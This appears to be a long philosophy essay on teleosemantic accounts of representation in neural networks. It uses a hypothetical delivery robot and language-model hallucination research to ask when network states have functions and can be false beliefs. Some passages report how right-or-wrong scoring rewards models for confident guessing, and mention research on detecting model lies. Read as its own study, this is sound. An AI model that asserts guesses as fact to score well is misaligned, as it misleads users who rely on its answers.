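Other states may be about text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a theory like Millikan's to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network. He argues that the embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

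Williams proposes an experiment that could help to show, in a particular case, whether a model represents word patterns or facts about the world. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so a model's activations could fit word patterns better than they fit the real relation between countries and capitals, or the other way round. Researchers could adjust the activations to improve one fit or the other and see which adjustment helps the model more. If the model has had only pre-training, they should judge this by how probable its text is, since that is what its training rewarded.

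Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed two models' activations away from those that corresponded to a city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. Williams objects that they scored the answers for truth, although both models had only been pre-trained. They also didn't test whether disrupting the fit with word patterns would have reduced accuracy as much.

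### Functions and goals

Butlin argues that both supervised and reinforcement learning can give functions to the parts of a network, but only reinforcement learning can give a goal to the system as a whole. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned from labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. The activations that lead it to label an image "panda" have a function, but AlexNet as a whole has no goal. Its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, and its training only compared each label with the correct one.

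In reinforcement learning, what the system does affects the situation it faces next, and the training takes this into account. Butlin's main example is Q-learning, which a system called DQN used to play Atari games at a human level. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, the system corrects its estimate in proportion to

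$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the delivery robot learns in this way, with all its estimates starting at 0, γ at 0.9, and each correction equal to half the result of the formula. It takes a lift to the right floor, makes the delivery and receives a reward of 10, so its estimate for taking the lift rises to 5. The next time it calls the lift, it receives no reward, but it reaches a situation in which the best action has an estimate of 5. The formula gives 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for calling the lift rises to 2.25. The robot becomes more likely to call the lift because of what this leads to, even though calling it has never itself brought a reward, and for Butlin this is what having a goal requires.

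D could have developed in the same way, since going to the dock brings no reward in itself. This gives some support to the idea that D is a desire, although Butlin warns that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. On his account, the robot would still have its goal after its makers froze its weights, because its behaviour would still result from that learning. A language model with only next-word pre-training has no goals, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs, but reinforcement learning afterwards could give it some.

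Suppose the makers record everything this robot does and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy it. The second robot also heads for distant docks and drains its battery. Butlin holds that such an imitator is not an agent, because its learning took no account of the results of its actions. The state that sends it to the dock would have only the function of matching the recordings, and it would still perform that function fully when the battery ran flat.

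One could object that the recordings include trips to the dock only because those trips usually led to a fuller battery. Butlin accepts that this explains where the training data came from, but denies that it makes the imitator an agent. The etiological view may not have to agree with him about the state's function. On Millikan's view, people can pass on functions by copying one another's customs. If a cook soaks beans only because her mother did, the soaking may still have the function of softening them.

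### Useful parts without functions of their own

Even if training gives functions to some parts of a network, it may not give one to every useful part. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, makes a similar point about brains. Neuroscientists often train a network to do something people can do and then compare its activity with the brain's. She warns that this can mislead them if the ability did not have its own history of optimisation. For example, people can play chess, but brains did not evolve to play it, so it would be astonishing if they worked like a program built for chess. Telling zebras from tigers did help our ancestors survive, but they could do it because they were good at recognising things in general. A network trained only on zebras and tigers might just check whether the animal is black and white.

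The warning also applies to the parts of a trained network. Suppose a researcher notices that K switches off whenever there is a cleaning trolley in the corridor, and decides that K's function is to indicate that no trolley is there. He would say K was wrong to switch off for a filing cabinet. But training more likely shaped K to deal with obstacles of every kind. Elber-Dorozko cites work by Jonas and Kording, who used standard neuroscientific methods to study a microprocessor running video games. Their results suggested that some transistors were specifically for *Donkey Kong*, although nobody had designed them for any particular game.

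A weight also does not have a function just because it is still there at the end of training. If changing a weight would make no difference to the error, gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value.

Researchers can test claims about function in networks by rerunning the training, which they can't do with brains. They could train the robot first in buildings without trolleys, then in buildings without any obstacles, and see whether K develops each time. If K develops without trolleys but not when all obstacles are removed, they have good evidence that obstacles in general explain why the robot has K.

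### Rules that people write

Suppose a programmer had written D as a rule, rather than D coming from training. The rule would have no history of success, but it would have a purpose, because she wrote it to keep the battery charged. It would have that purpose even if it failed the first time the robot used it, just as a newly invented can opener is for opening cans even if it never opens one. If she later wanted the robots to run flat, the rule would still be for charging them, because its purpose depends on why she wrote it, not on what she wants later.

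It is less clear that such a rule could amount to a desire. Dretske held that thought governs a creature's behaviour only if learning has connected the behaviour to an internal state. A thermostat has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its makers built in that connection, so on his view no thought is involved. Butlin reports Daniel Dennett's objection that it is unclear why learning should count when evolution and design don't.

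*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports Hurshman's 2024 argument that the parts of opaque networks cannot get functions from their makers' intentions. To give a part a function by intending it to do something, engineers would need beliefs about how the part works. The robot's makers trained it to deliver parcels, but they had no beliefs about K, so by this argument their intentions did not give K a function.

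The 2026 paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, and the paper argues that this was enough to give the minerals the function of forming plates. K could similarly have the function of helping with deliveries. However, this is an alternative to the etiological view, because it bases functions on what people currently design or use a system for, regardless of its training. If Hurshman is right, any function K has must come from its training.

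### Copies, merged models, edits and accidents

The company trains one network and copies its weights to the other robots in the fleet, so most of the robots have never been through training. This is an easy case for the etiological view, because the copies have K as a result of what K did in the original. K can therefore be false in a new robot facing a glass wall, even if K has never been true in that robot.

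Engineers can also merge two networks with the same layout by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. If both networks began as copies of the trained robot's network and have changed only a little since, the merged network will probably still contain K. K will have inherited its function from both networks, much as a child's heart inherits its function from both parents, and K can be false.

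If the engineers trained the two networks separately, the averaged network may contain a state that neither of them had, perhaps one that activates in response to shadows. Nothing this state did explains why it is there, so it has no selected function and can't be false. Biology has similar cases. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses Krohs's objection that an organism's environment can give it new traits without selection for them, and that Millikan's theory can't assign functions to such traits. Millikan could appeal to derived functions, but this is less convincing for averaging than for gradient descent, which has a better claim to be a way of making states that fit their surroundings. The new state could still acquire a function later if the engineers tried many mergers and kept this one because the state made the network drive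 better.

Editing a network by hand can leave a state's function unchanged or create a new state with its own function. If an engineer changes one weight and K now comes on in front of brick walls too, K keeps its function, as a heart does after an injury. K is false in front of the brick, and because the edit has damaged the network, this is a malfunction even in the narrow sense. If she instead adds a new state that comes on for faint reflections and stops the robot, she has the kind of belief about a part that Hurshman says engineers usually lack. The new state has the function of detecting glass because she intended it to, and it is false if it comes on for a wet floor. If a memory fault happened to create the same state, the state would not have a function.

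In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature, now known as Swampman, that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically identical to a living person. The equivalent here is a random number generator that happens to produce all the robot's trained weights. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in a number with about 4.8 million digits. It is still possible, and on the etiological view the resulting network's version of K has no function and no content, so a robot with this network isn't wrong about anything when it drives into glass, although a trained robot with the same weights would be.

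Many people find this hard to believe. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why defenders of the view accept it. Suppose you are having a heart attack, and at that moment an exact double of you forms in a swamp. Your heart is failing to do what hearts were selected to do, but the double's heart wasn't selected for anything, so it isn't supposed to do anything. Defenders also say that their theory of representation is empirical, and that intuitions about such strange cases shouldn't count for much against it.

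Lalor thinks that Swampman could have thoughts almost immediately. He imagines being about to wave away a fly when his double appears. If there is also a fly near the double, the double will go on waving and follow the fly with his eyes; otherwise he will soon stop. So after a few moments, the double is still waving *because* there is a fly, and Lalor claims that the states controlling his movements are by then about the fly. Millikan and Neander think that without an evolutionary history even learning can't begin, and that Swampman could acquire only replicas of beliefs.

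The random network could acquire a history in a more ordinary way. Suppose an engineer generates many random networks, tests them in real corridors, and keeps only this one because it drives well. If Garson's theory applies to artefacts, and the networks count as a population because she is choosing among them, this network's K now has a function and can be false in front of glass. Before the test, the network had the same weights but couldn't be wrong about anything.

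## Why is a state kept when it is always wrong in one domain?

K can be false in front of every glass wall because it got its content from being right in enough corridors. Training kept K because the rewards in those corridors outweighed the penalties for hitting glass.

So a tendency that fails every time in one kind of building can survive if it does well enough in the others. A few invented numbers illustrate how well it has to do.

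### The arithmetic of K

Suppose that driving along a clear path earns 1 point, a collision loses 3, and stopping earns nothing. An episode is an occasion on which K switches on. Ninety per cent of episodes happen in ordinary buildings, where K is right 98 per cent of the time and wrong in the other 2 per cent, perhaps because a low box is beneath the camera's view. The other 10 per cent of episodes happen in glass buildings, where K is always wrong.

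In ordinary buildings, K earns an average of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 3, or 0.92 points per episode. Its average over all the buildings is

$$0.9 \times 0.92 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.528$$

In 1,000 episodes, the robot gains 882 points from clear corridors, loses 54 by hitting boxes and loses 300 by hitting glass, for a total of 528. A robot that never drove would score 0, so K is well worth having.

If the robot could also detect glass and stop, it would earn 0.828 points per episode, minus any points lost by having the detector. Since K alone earns 0.528, the detector raises the score only if that loss is less than 0.3. In an animal, the loss might come from the energy needed to run a more complicated brain. In a network of fixed size, the detector might take up connections that the robot could have used for something else, or engineers might have added a penalty for large weights.

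The value of a detector depends heavily on how common glass is:

| Share of episodes in glass buildings | Average for K alone | Average with a detector, before its cost | Highest cost at which the detector pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.528 | 0.828 | 0.300 |
| 30% | −0.256 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

Relying on K alone scores worse than standing still when glass buildings exceed about 23 per cent of episodes. This happens in the last row, so the detector there only has to beat the score of 0 for standing still. The threshold also depends on the penalty for collisions. With glass at 10 per cent, K would still beat standing still with a collision penalty of 7 points, but not with a penalty of 8.

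However, training can change K even when K does well on average, because it can change how the robot responds to particular images. If the glass had a faint reflection, the crashes would tend to train the network to respond differently to images with reflections. K's error will therefore last only if the camera provides no such cue, if using the cue would hurt performance more than it helps, or if training ends too soon.

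With a perfectly clean pane, the two images are the same, so training on single camera images cannot teach the robot to tell them apart. It has to respond to every unbroken image in the same way. Driving is the better response if the way is clear more than 75 per cent of the time, and in this example it is clear 88.2 per cent of the time.

### Errors that training never included

Now suppose all the training buildings had solid walls. K earns 0.92 points per episode, and a glass detector adds nothing, so even a slight drawback is a reason not to have one. K will be wrong in front of every glass wall the robot meets later, but those errors didn't happen in training, so K's successes didn't have to outweigh them.

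In the first version of the story, engineers could get rid of K by raising the penalty for hitting glass. In the second, even a million-point penalty would change nothing, because the robot would never incur it.

Training without glass also doesn't determine what the robot will do in front of glass. Two robots might get the same score in solid-walled buildings even if one goes into K only when the image is unbroken and free of reflections, and the other ignores reflections. The first might stop at a glass wall that the second hits. Training explains why the second robot has K, but not why it has a version that fails in front of glass. That might depend on the random weights it started with.

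Chance can determine whether a rare domain appears in training. If glass turns up once in 100,000 episodes on average and training lasts for 10,000, about 90 per cent of training runs will include no glass. On the etiological view, the history of the particular run matters, so two robots from the same factory could differ in whether glass ever counted against K.

### Shortcuts and the distinctions worth drawing

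Machine-learning researchers call a feature like the unbroken image a *shortcut*. A shortcut is easy to learn and goes with the right answer in most of the training data, but it isn't what the designers intended the system to learn. Suppose someone trains a network to recognise boats, and nearly all the boats in the photographs are on water. The network may learn to respond to water. It will then do well on most photographs but miss every boat on a trailer.

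Shortcuts tend to appear early in training because they are easy to learn, and once the network has one, there is less error left to correct. If the training photographs included a few trailers, the network's successes elsewhere outweighed its mistakes on them, and if there were none, it made no mistakes on trailers that training could correct.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out a mathematical version of this for models that predict the next word. It analyzes which differences in the world a model must track to predict text as well as possible.

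Suppose some stories are set in a building with an open doorway and others in one with a glass door. If the stories always continue the same way in both buildings, a model can treat the two as one without predicting any worse. If they sometimes continue differently, a model that treats the buildings as one has to divide its probability between the two continuations. Dalla Riva proves that the lowest error the model can reach is the unavoidable uncertainty of the text plus the error added by merging situations in this way. The added error is zero only if the model merges no situations that its training text continues differently.

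The theory then adds a charge for drawing distinctions. A model that minimises its error plus this charge should tell two situations apart only if

$$\text{average gain in prediction} > \beta \, h(\lambda)$$

Here β is the penalty per unit of complexity, and λ is the share of cases that belong to one of the two situations. The function h(λ) = −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ) is the amount of information needed to tell which situation a case belongs to, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

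If 10 per cent of the stories have glass doors, h is 0.469 bits. Suppose the next word is the same for both buildings in 49 passages out of 50. In the fiftieth, it is always "ouch" if the door is glass and "hello" if it's an open doorway. Knowing which building it is reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word by 0.469 bits in that passage and by nothing in the others, an average of 0.0094 bits per passage. So the distinction is worth drawing only if β is below 1/50.

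This resembles weighing a glass detector's benefit against the resources it needs, except that the detector needs the same resources however rare glass is, whereas h gets smaller as glass gets rarer. If only 1 per cent of the stories had glass doors, the model would still draw the distinction whenever β was below 1/50, because the gain and the penalty would shrink together. So in this example, the model drops the distinction when the text seldom reveals it, however common glass doors are. A fixed requirement seems more natural for K, since a network presumably doesn't need fewer connections to recognise something just because it is rare. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises this combination of error and complexity.

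The paper's experiments use very small language models because the relevant quantities are easy to measure in them. In one experiment, models trained on English, French and German made larger prediction errors on Italian and Finnish, and even larger errors on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered. Their predictions also differed more from each other as the text became less familiar. These results fit the theory, but most people would have expected them without it.

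Another experiment is more informative about K. Models learned to predict code written in Lisp, which uses many brackets, and nobody had labelled any of the code as correct or incorrect. The experiment tested whether correct code was more predictable to them than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained on code without brackets scored −0.002, which is effectively zero. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did.

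So a tenth of the training data was enough to teach the models more than half of what they could learn about brackets. But brackets are easy to see. If a robot still has K after meeting glass in a tenth of its episodes, that is probably because glass is hard for it to see, not because a tenth is too little to learn from. This comparison is weak evidence, since the models were tiny and were predicting text, not driving.

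### When a false belief is useful

K's errors don't help the robot, and training keeps K despite them. But some false beliefs might survive *because* they are false. McKay and Dennett's *The Evolution of Misbelief* discusses several ways this could happen.

The best-known explanation is Haselton and Buss's error management theory. Suppose an animal can't tell whether some food is poisonous. If it wrongly avoids the food, it misses a meal, but if it wrongly eats the food, it may die. An animal that judges too many foods to be poisonous could therefore live longer than one that makes fewer mistakes overall. Haselton and Buss used this reasoning to explain an apparent tendency of men to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They argued that a missed chance to reproduce reduces a man's reproductive success more than fruitless courtship does.

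Error management can't explain K, because K leads to the worse kind of mistake. The robot misses out on 1 point when it stops needlessly, but loses 3 when it collides. Error management would favour a robot that stopped too often.

McKay and Dennett also mention an earlier example of Dennett's that comes closer to K. An animal may do well to believe that it can't beat some rivals that it could beat, partly because drawing the line in the right place would take finer discrimination. Like K, this false belief removes the need for a detector, although the animal still errs on the safe side.

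One objection to error management is that cautious behaviour doesn't require a false belief. People look both ways before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it's empty. They need only believe that a car might be coming, which is true even if there isn't one.

Similarly, perhaps K means only that the way is *probably* clear, and the robot drives because the odds are good enough. It could be true in front of glass that the way is probably clear, and then the robot would have no false belief.

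The etiological view can reasonably answer that the robot reached the end of the corridor because the way was clear. If the way had been probably clear but actually blocked, driving would have failed. Papineau takes a similar approach in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, where he sets aside decisions made under uncertainty and works out a belief's content from cases in which the agent holds it fully. The objection would be stronger if K came in degrees and the robot needed a stronger K before driving with a fragile parcel, but K as described is either on or off.

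McKay and Dennett ask whether evolution has produced any false beliefs that are useful in themselves, rather than tolerable side effects of something useful. They conclude that, of the candidates they consider, only *positive illusions* qualify, such as an unrealistically high opinion of oneself. K is a side effect, like the distortion in a car mirror that makes other cars look farther away than they are. Drivers don't benefit from the distortion, but they accept it because it comes with a wider view.

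Errors that occur everywhere are often unstable, because a system can learn to compensate for them. People who put on glasses that invert or distort everything they see are badly disabled at first, but within a few days they adapt and act almost effortlessly. Similarly, if K were wrong everywhere, the robot's motor system could learn to do the opposite of what it now does when K is on. It can't adapt in this way to an error that occurs only in front of glass, because K gives it no way to tell glass from a clear corridor. So a state that is wrong in only one domain may last longer than a state that is wrong in all of them.

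### Why more mistakes can be better

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, show that a creature can sometimes do better by having beliefs that are more often false. They compare two frogs that live among flies and airgun pellets. The first has a single state for both, which they interpret as the belief that there is a fly or a pellet. This belief is never false, but the frog eats every pellet it sees. The second frog has separate beliefs about flies and pellets and sometimes confuses them. It eats only what it takes to be a fly. The second frog does better if

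$$c \, s_2 (1 - e_2) > b \, s_1 e_1$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities of meeting a fly and a pellet, b is the benefit of eating a fly, and c is the harm from eating a pellet. The chance of mistaking a fly for a pellet is e₁, and the chance of mistaking a pellet for a fly is e₂. The left side is the harm the second frog avoids, and the right side is the food it misses.

We can use the same formula to work out how good a glass detector has to be. The robot meets a clear way in 88.2 per cent of episodes and glass in 10 per cent, with b at 1 and c at 3. A detector that missed half the glass would save 0.15 points per episode. Ignoring its other drawbacks, it would be worth having as long as it mistook fewer than about 17 per cent of clear corridors for glass. A robot with this detector would sometimes falsely believe there was glass in an open corridor, which a robot with only K never does,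 but it would score more points.

In the paper's numerical example, pellets are five times as common as flies, and a frog loses 80 by eating a pellet and gains 2 by eating a fly. The second frog would then do better than the first even if it misidentified 99 per cent of both. But under these assumptions, a frog that never ate anything would do better than either. The example shows that making mistakes can be better than one particular alternative, but it doesn't show that the second frog would evolve.

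The first frog also shows that selection depends only indirectly on truth. If its single state meant "fly", the state would be false for every pellet, but the frog would eat the same things and be equally fit. Similarly, K earns 0.528 whether it means "the way is clear" or "the way is clear or glass". So the arithmetic can't determine what a state means, and we still need a theory of content for that.

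Papineau argues that some beliefs have a special purpose as well as their normal one. This is his reply to the objection that useful false beliefs may seem to be a problem for a theory that says beliefs are supposed to be true. He thinks special purposes arise because evolution gave us desires for things like warmth and safety, which usually help us to leave descendants but sometimes don't. When satisfying a desire would make us less likely to leave descendants, a false belief can stop us from satisfying it.

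Training could conceivably do the same. Suppose a delivery robot has a strong desire not to be touched, and misses deliveries because it won't enter crowded lifts. Training might give it the belief that people in lifts always step back. The belief is often false, so the robot gets touched, but it makes more deliveries.

In *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, Sullivan-Bissett (2014) suggests instead that the mechanisms that produce our beliefs have two functions, to produce true beliefs and to produce beliefs that help the believer function effectively. If the same is true of the robot, its belief about lifts may serve the second function even when the belief is false. K serves neither function when the robot is in front of glass.

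### Is it a malfunction?

There are at least three reasons why K might be on when the way isn't clear. A part may be broken, as when a loose cable keeps K on in front of a brick wall. The robot may be intact but in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Or the error may come from a limit of the design that training didn't remove. When the robot drives into glass, the cause is a mismatch with training if there was no glass in training, and a design limit if there was glass but K's successes outweighed the crashes.

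McKay and Dennett start with manufactured things, where it's easier to say what counts as a malfunction. An expensive watch that loses ten seconds a day is malfunctioning if it was advertised as not doing so. A cheap watch that loses a minute a day may be working properly, if that is within its warranty. An expensive watch that stops after an hour in a hot oven hasn't malfunctioned in their sense, because nobody promised it would survive that.

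They also imagine a computer program that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. If a glitch makes it give the wrong answer about a falling apple, it has malfunctioned. If someone asks about an apple moving at close to the speed of light, the program will run perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Whether this is a malfunction depends on whether the programmer meant the program to solve such problems.

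By this standard, a robot that drives into glass is defective if its makers sold it for use in any office, but not if they warned users in the manual to keep it away from glass. That may be what a customer needs to know, but the makers could change the manual without changing K or its history, so we can't use this standard to determine whether K is failing to do what it was selected to do.

No manufacturer has specified what counts as a breakdown in an animal, so McKay and Dennett use Millikan's historical idea of normal functioning to distinguish breakdowns from errors that a healthy animal makes. A short-sighted person's eyes aren't functioning normally, but the visual system is functioning normally when a straight stick looks bent in water. McKay and Dennett say an immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is also functioning normally, since there were no transplants when immune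 systems evolved.

They treat the stick and the transplant as the same kind of case, because nothing is broken in either. But people have presumably always seen sticks in water, and natural selection did not remove the mistake of seeing them as bent, so the bent stick is like K in a robot that trained with glass. Immune systems evolved without exposure to transplants, so the transplant is like K in a robot that trained without glass.

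We can't distinguish the two versions of K by Millikan's normal conditions, because K never performed its function in front of glass, whether or not there was glass in training. To tell a mismatch from a design limit, we have to know which conditions were present during selection, including those in which K failed.

In both versions, then, K malfunctions only in the broad sense. Training never gave the robot a glass detector, and no other robot in the fleet has one, so lacking one isn't a defect.

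Sullivan-Bissett offers a more general way to make this point. She proposes that things of the same functional kind must share a structural property, which sets a standard that an individual can depart from. A robot with a loose cable departs from the structure that training produced, but a robot in front of glass still has that structure.

The line between the two isn't always sharp. McKay and Dennett ask how tired someone has to be before a mistaken belief counts as a breakdown, and they doubt that any distinction could settle every such case. Similarly, the robot's lens might get slightly cloudier each month until K starts coming on in front of pale walls. There may be no single month in which the clouding becomes a defect.

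Some philosophers have argued that we can't use biology to distinguish an error from a malfunction. *Normativity* (Toribio 2008) discusses John Haugeland's example of a bird species that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. Haugeland holds that when a healthy bird rejects a harmless yellow butterfly, we have no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because the bird is responding to yellow as healthy birds do.

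Toribio thinks the bird does make a mistake. It uses yellow as a sign of poison to find safe food, and here the sign fails although nothing is wrong with the bird. She calls this *mindless misrepresentation*, and both versions of K in front of glass seem to be examples. Haugeland could still say that K responds correctly to an unbroken image, and Neander's theory also counts K as true there. So Toribio's reply works only if we have already decided that K is about the way ahead.

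She distinguishes mindless misrepresentation from *cognitive error*, a mistake that someone should have avoided. Her example is a logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learnt that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask him for his reasons, and he can see where his reasoning went wrong. In her view, theories based on biological function allow for the bird's kind of error but haven't explained the logician's. The robot has no reasons to give for K, so it isn't at fault in this way.

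If K means that the way is clear, then K is false in front of glass, whether or not the training included glass. Someone who thinks that only broken things malfunction can call K a mismatch or a design limit and still accept the rest of the account.

The label matters more to an engineer trying to find the problem. If one robot hits a wall because of a loose cable, a new cable will fix it, and the other robots are probably fine. If the cause is a mismatch or a design limit, she won't find anything broken, and every robot with the same weights is likely to hit the same glass.

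She also needs to know whether the training lacked glass or the camera couldn't detect it. If there was no glass in training, adding some may be enough, provided the camera can detect it. If training already included plenty of glass that the camera couldn't detect, adding more won't help the robot see it. Once the share passes 23 per cent, the robot will do best to stop driving altogether.

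## Are the false statements of language models false beliefs?

In the robot example, K is a belief by stipulation. With a real language model, we start with only what it writes, and a false sentence doesn't always express a false belief.

Suppose a model writes that a village bridge opened in 1829, when it actually opened in 1832. The model may believe the bridge opened in 1829. It may have no idea when the bridge opened, and have picked a plausible year. It may be playing a Victorian tour guide who gets dates wrong. Or it may be completing a leaflet about the bridge and giving the year printed in most such leaflets.

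If a language model believes that a bridge opened in 1829, it should give that year however we phrase the question, use it to work out the bridge's age, and stand by it when challenged. If it is guessing, the year should vary between attempts. If it is playing a tour guide, it should give a different answer once the role ends. If it is predicting what people write, it might put 1829 in a leaflet and 1832 in an engineering report.

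Only the model that believes the bridge opened in 1829 has a false belief. A model that guesses may accurately represent 1829 as one of many possible years. When a model plays the tour guide, the mistake is the character's. A model that correctly predicts the leaflet's text has made no error by the standard of pre-training, which rewards probable text.

Researchers who study lying need to distinguish false beliefs from other causes of false statements, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that different beliefs may produce identical behaviour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives a practical definition of a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and tests for this by asking each question five times. This should exclude most guesses and role-played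 answers, but not popular mistakes that the model repeats out of habit.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

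Kalai and colleagues explain such false statements partly by pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by finding it in its training text. If many birthdays appear there only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pre-trained model will answer falsely about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share that appear exactly once. If that share is 20 per cent, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

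The proof applies to models that are *calibrated*, which means roughly that the answers to which they assign a 30 per cent chance of being right are right 30 per cent of the time. A program that looked up answers in a database and answered "I don't know" when it found none would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

The rest of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns what happens after pre-training. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine score answers this way. Under this scoring, a guess earns more points on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, and any training reward that scores answers the same way also favors guessing.

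A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses k points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,k$$

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, the examiner should therefore set the penalty at

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, answering is worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, and if it is 9 points, above 90 per cent. A confidence threshold of 75 per cent requires a penalty of 3 points, although the paper gives 2. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in the instructions for each question.

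Suppose a test has 900 questions about well-known facts, of which a model answers 95 per cent correctly, and 100 about the birthdays of obscure people, which it doesn't know. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers lose none, the model scores 855 on the well-known facts. Guessing the birthdays adds about 0.3 points on average, because each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So the best policy is to answer every question, although the model will get nearly every birthday wrong.

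Training kept K because its successes elsewhere outweighed the crashes. Wrong birthdays don't need to be offset this way because the test doesn't penalize them, so guessing would be the best policy even if every question asked for an obscure birthday.

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a model that answers everything scores about 711, and one that answers "I don't know" to the birthdays scores 810. To get the higher score, the model has to be able to tell which questions it can't answer. A model that couldn't tell would score higher by answering everything than by answering nothing, unless the penalty was at least about 5.9 points.

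Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' activations carry information about their uncertainty. A model asked for an obscure person's birthday may therefore have a faint internal signal that it doesn't know the answer, and training could teach it to respond differently to such questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

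### A belief or a policy for asserting

Scoring answers only as right or wrong favours a policy of always giving the most likely answer. A policy isn't true or false, so the model could have this one without having any false beliefs. On the etiological view, the policy's function is to produce right answers. It fails to do so for nearly every obscure person's birthday, so the model's way of speaking malfunctions in the broad sense, even if none of its beliefs do.

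One could object that some state inside the model must have led it to answer 3 July. Other states of the same kind have helped the model give correct dates, so this one might mean that Kalai was born on 3 July, much as a bee's dance can indicate a direction where there has never been nectar. The state would then be a false belief.

It is not very convincing to call the state behind a false answer a false belief if the state affects nothing except that answer. The model gave three different dates when asked the same question three times, and it seems unlikely that it formed a new belief each time. More plausibly, it gave a small probability to many dates and chose one of them. A probability of 1 in 365 for 3 July may have been quite reasonable given what it knew. Training could therefore produce a model that makes confident false statements even though its uncertainty is accurate.

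Even an honest answer does not always express a belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest policy as one that only gives answers that are most likely according to the agent's own model of the world. On this definition, "3 July" is an honest answer even if the language model assigns all 365 dates the same probability. But nobody would say that a person who thought all the dates equally likely believed the answer was 3 July.

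The case that a language model has a false belief is stronger when it gives the same wrong birth date for someone every time and also uses that date in other tasks, such as working out the person's age or planning a birthday party.

### Models that say they don't know

If asserting and believing are separate, training should be able to change one without the other. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, provide some evidence that it can. They used the theory from cognitive behavioural therapy that a few core beliefs people hold about themselves shape how they react to events, explain them and decide whether to try.

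Researchers trained ten language models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Another model had written about 343 reactions from the perspective of each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. For each belief, the researchers trained a separate small set of weights to add to the original model.

The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. It describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one for each belief. The researchers treated the reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice.

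The main results come from five kinds of question not covered in training, such as what a person would notice or why something happened. Before training, the models chose the relevant belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, this rose by 14 to 24 percentage points in all ten models. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

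Training did more than make the models gloomier or more cheerful. When they chose a reply of the same tone as their training, it expressed the trained belief 46 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. But models trained to be "unlovable" moved more towards "worthless".

The researchers also gave some of the models factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. As they had predicted, training on "incapable" reactions made models choose this option more often. Without the option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. But on questions that both got right, the "incapable" versions gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" versions did. Only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training reactions contained that phrase, so the models were probably not just repeating it.

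A model can become less likely to state a fact without becoming less able to identify it as true. It could probably also become more likely to state claims it can't identify as true, and scoring answers only as right or wrong would encourage this.

It is less clear that the models believed they were incapable. If they did, the belief was false for the questions they could answer. People who believe they are incapable should show it most in situations that test their ability, but the models did not. When the researchers corrected for how likely each reply was after a neutral prompt, the shift in one model fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. This suggests that some of the effect came from a general preference for certain kinds of reply.

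The researchers didn't test how the models responded to evidence against the trained beliefs. They call a pattern of responses a "belief" only if it behaves as a belief should under the theory.

### Reading truth from activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. They give it many true and false statements, record its activations, and train a simple classifier called a *probe* to tell which statements are true. A linear probe calculates

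$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

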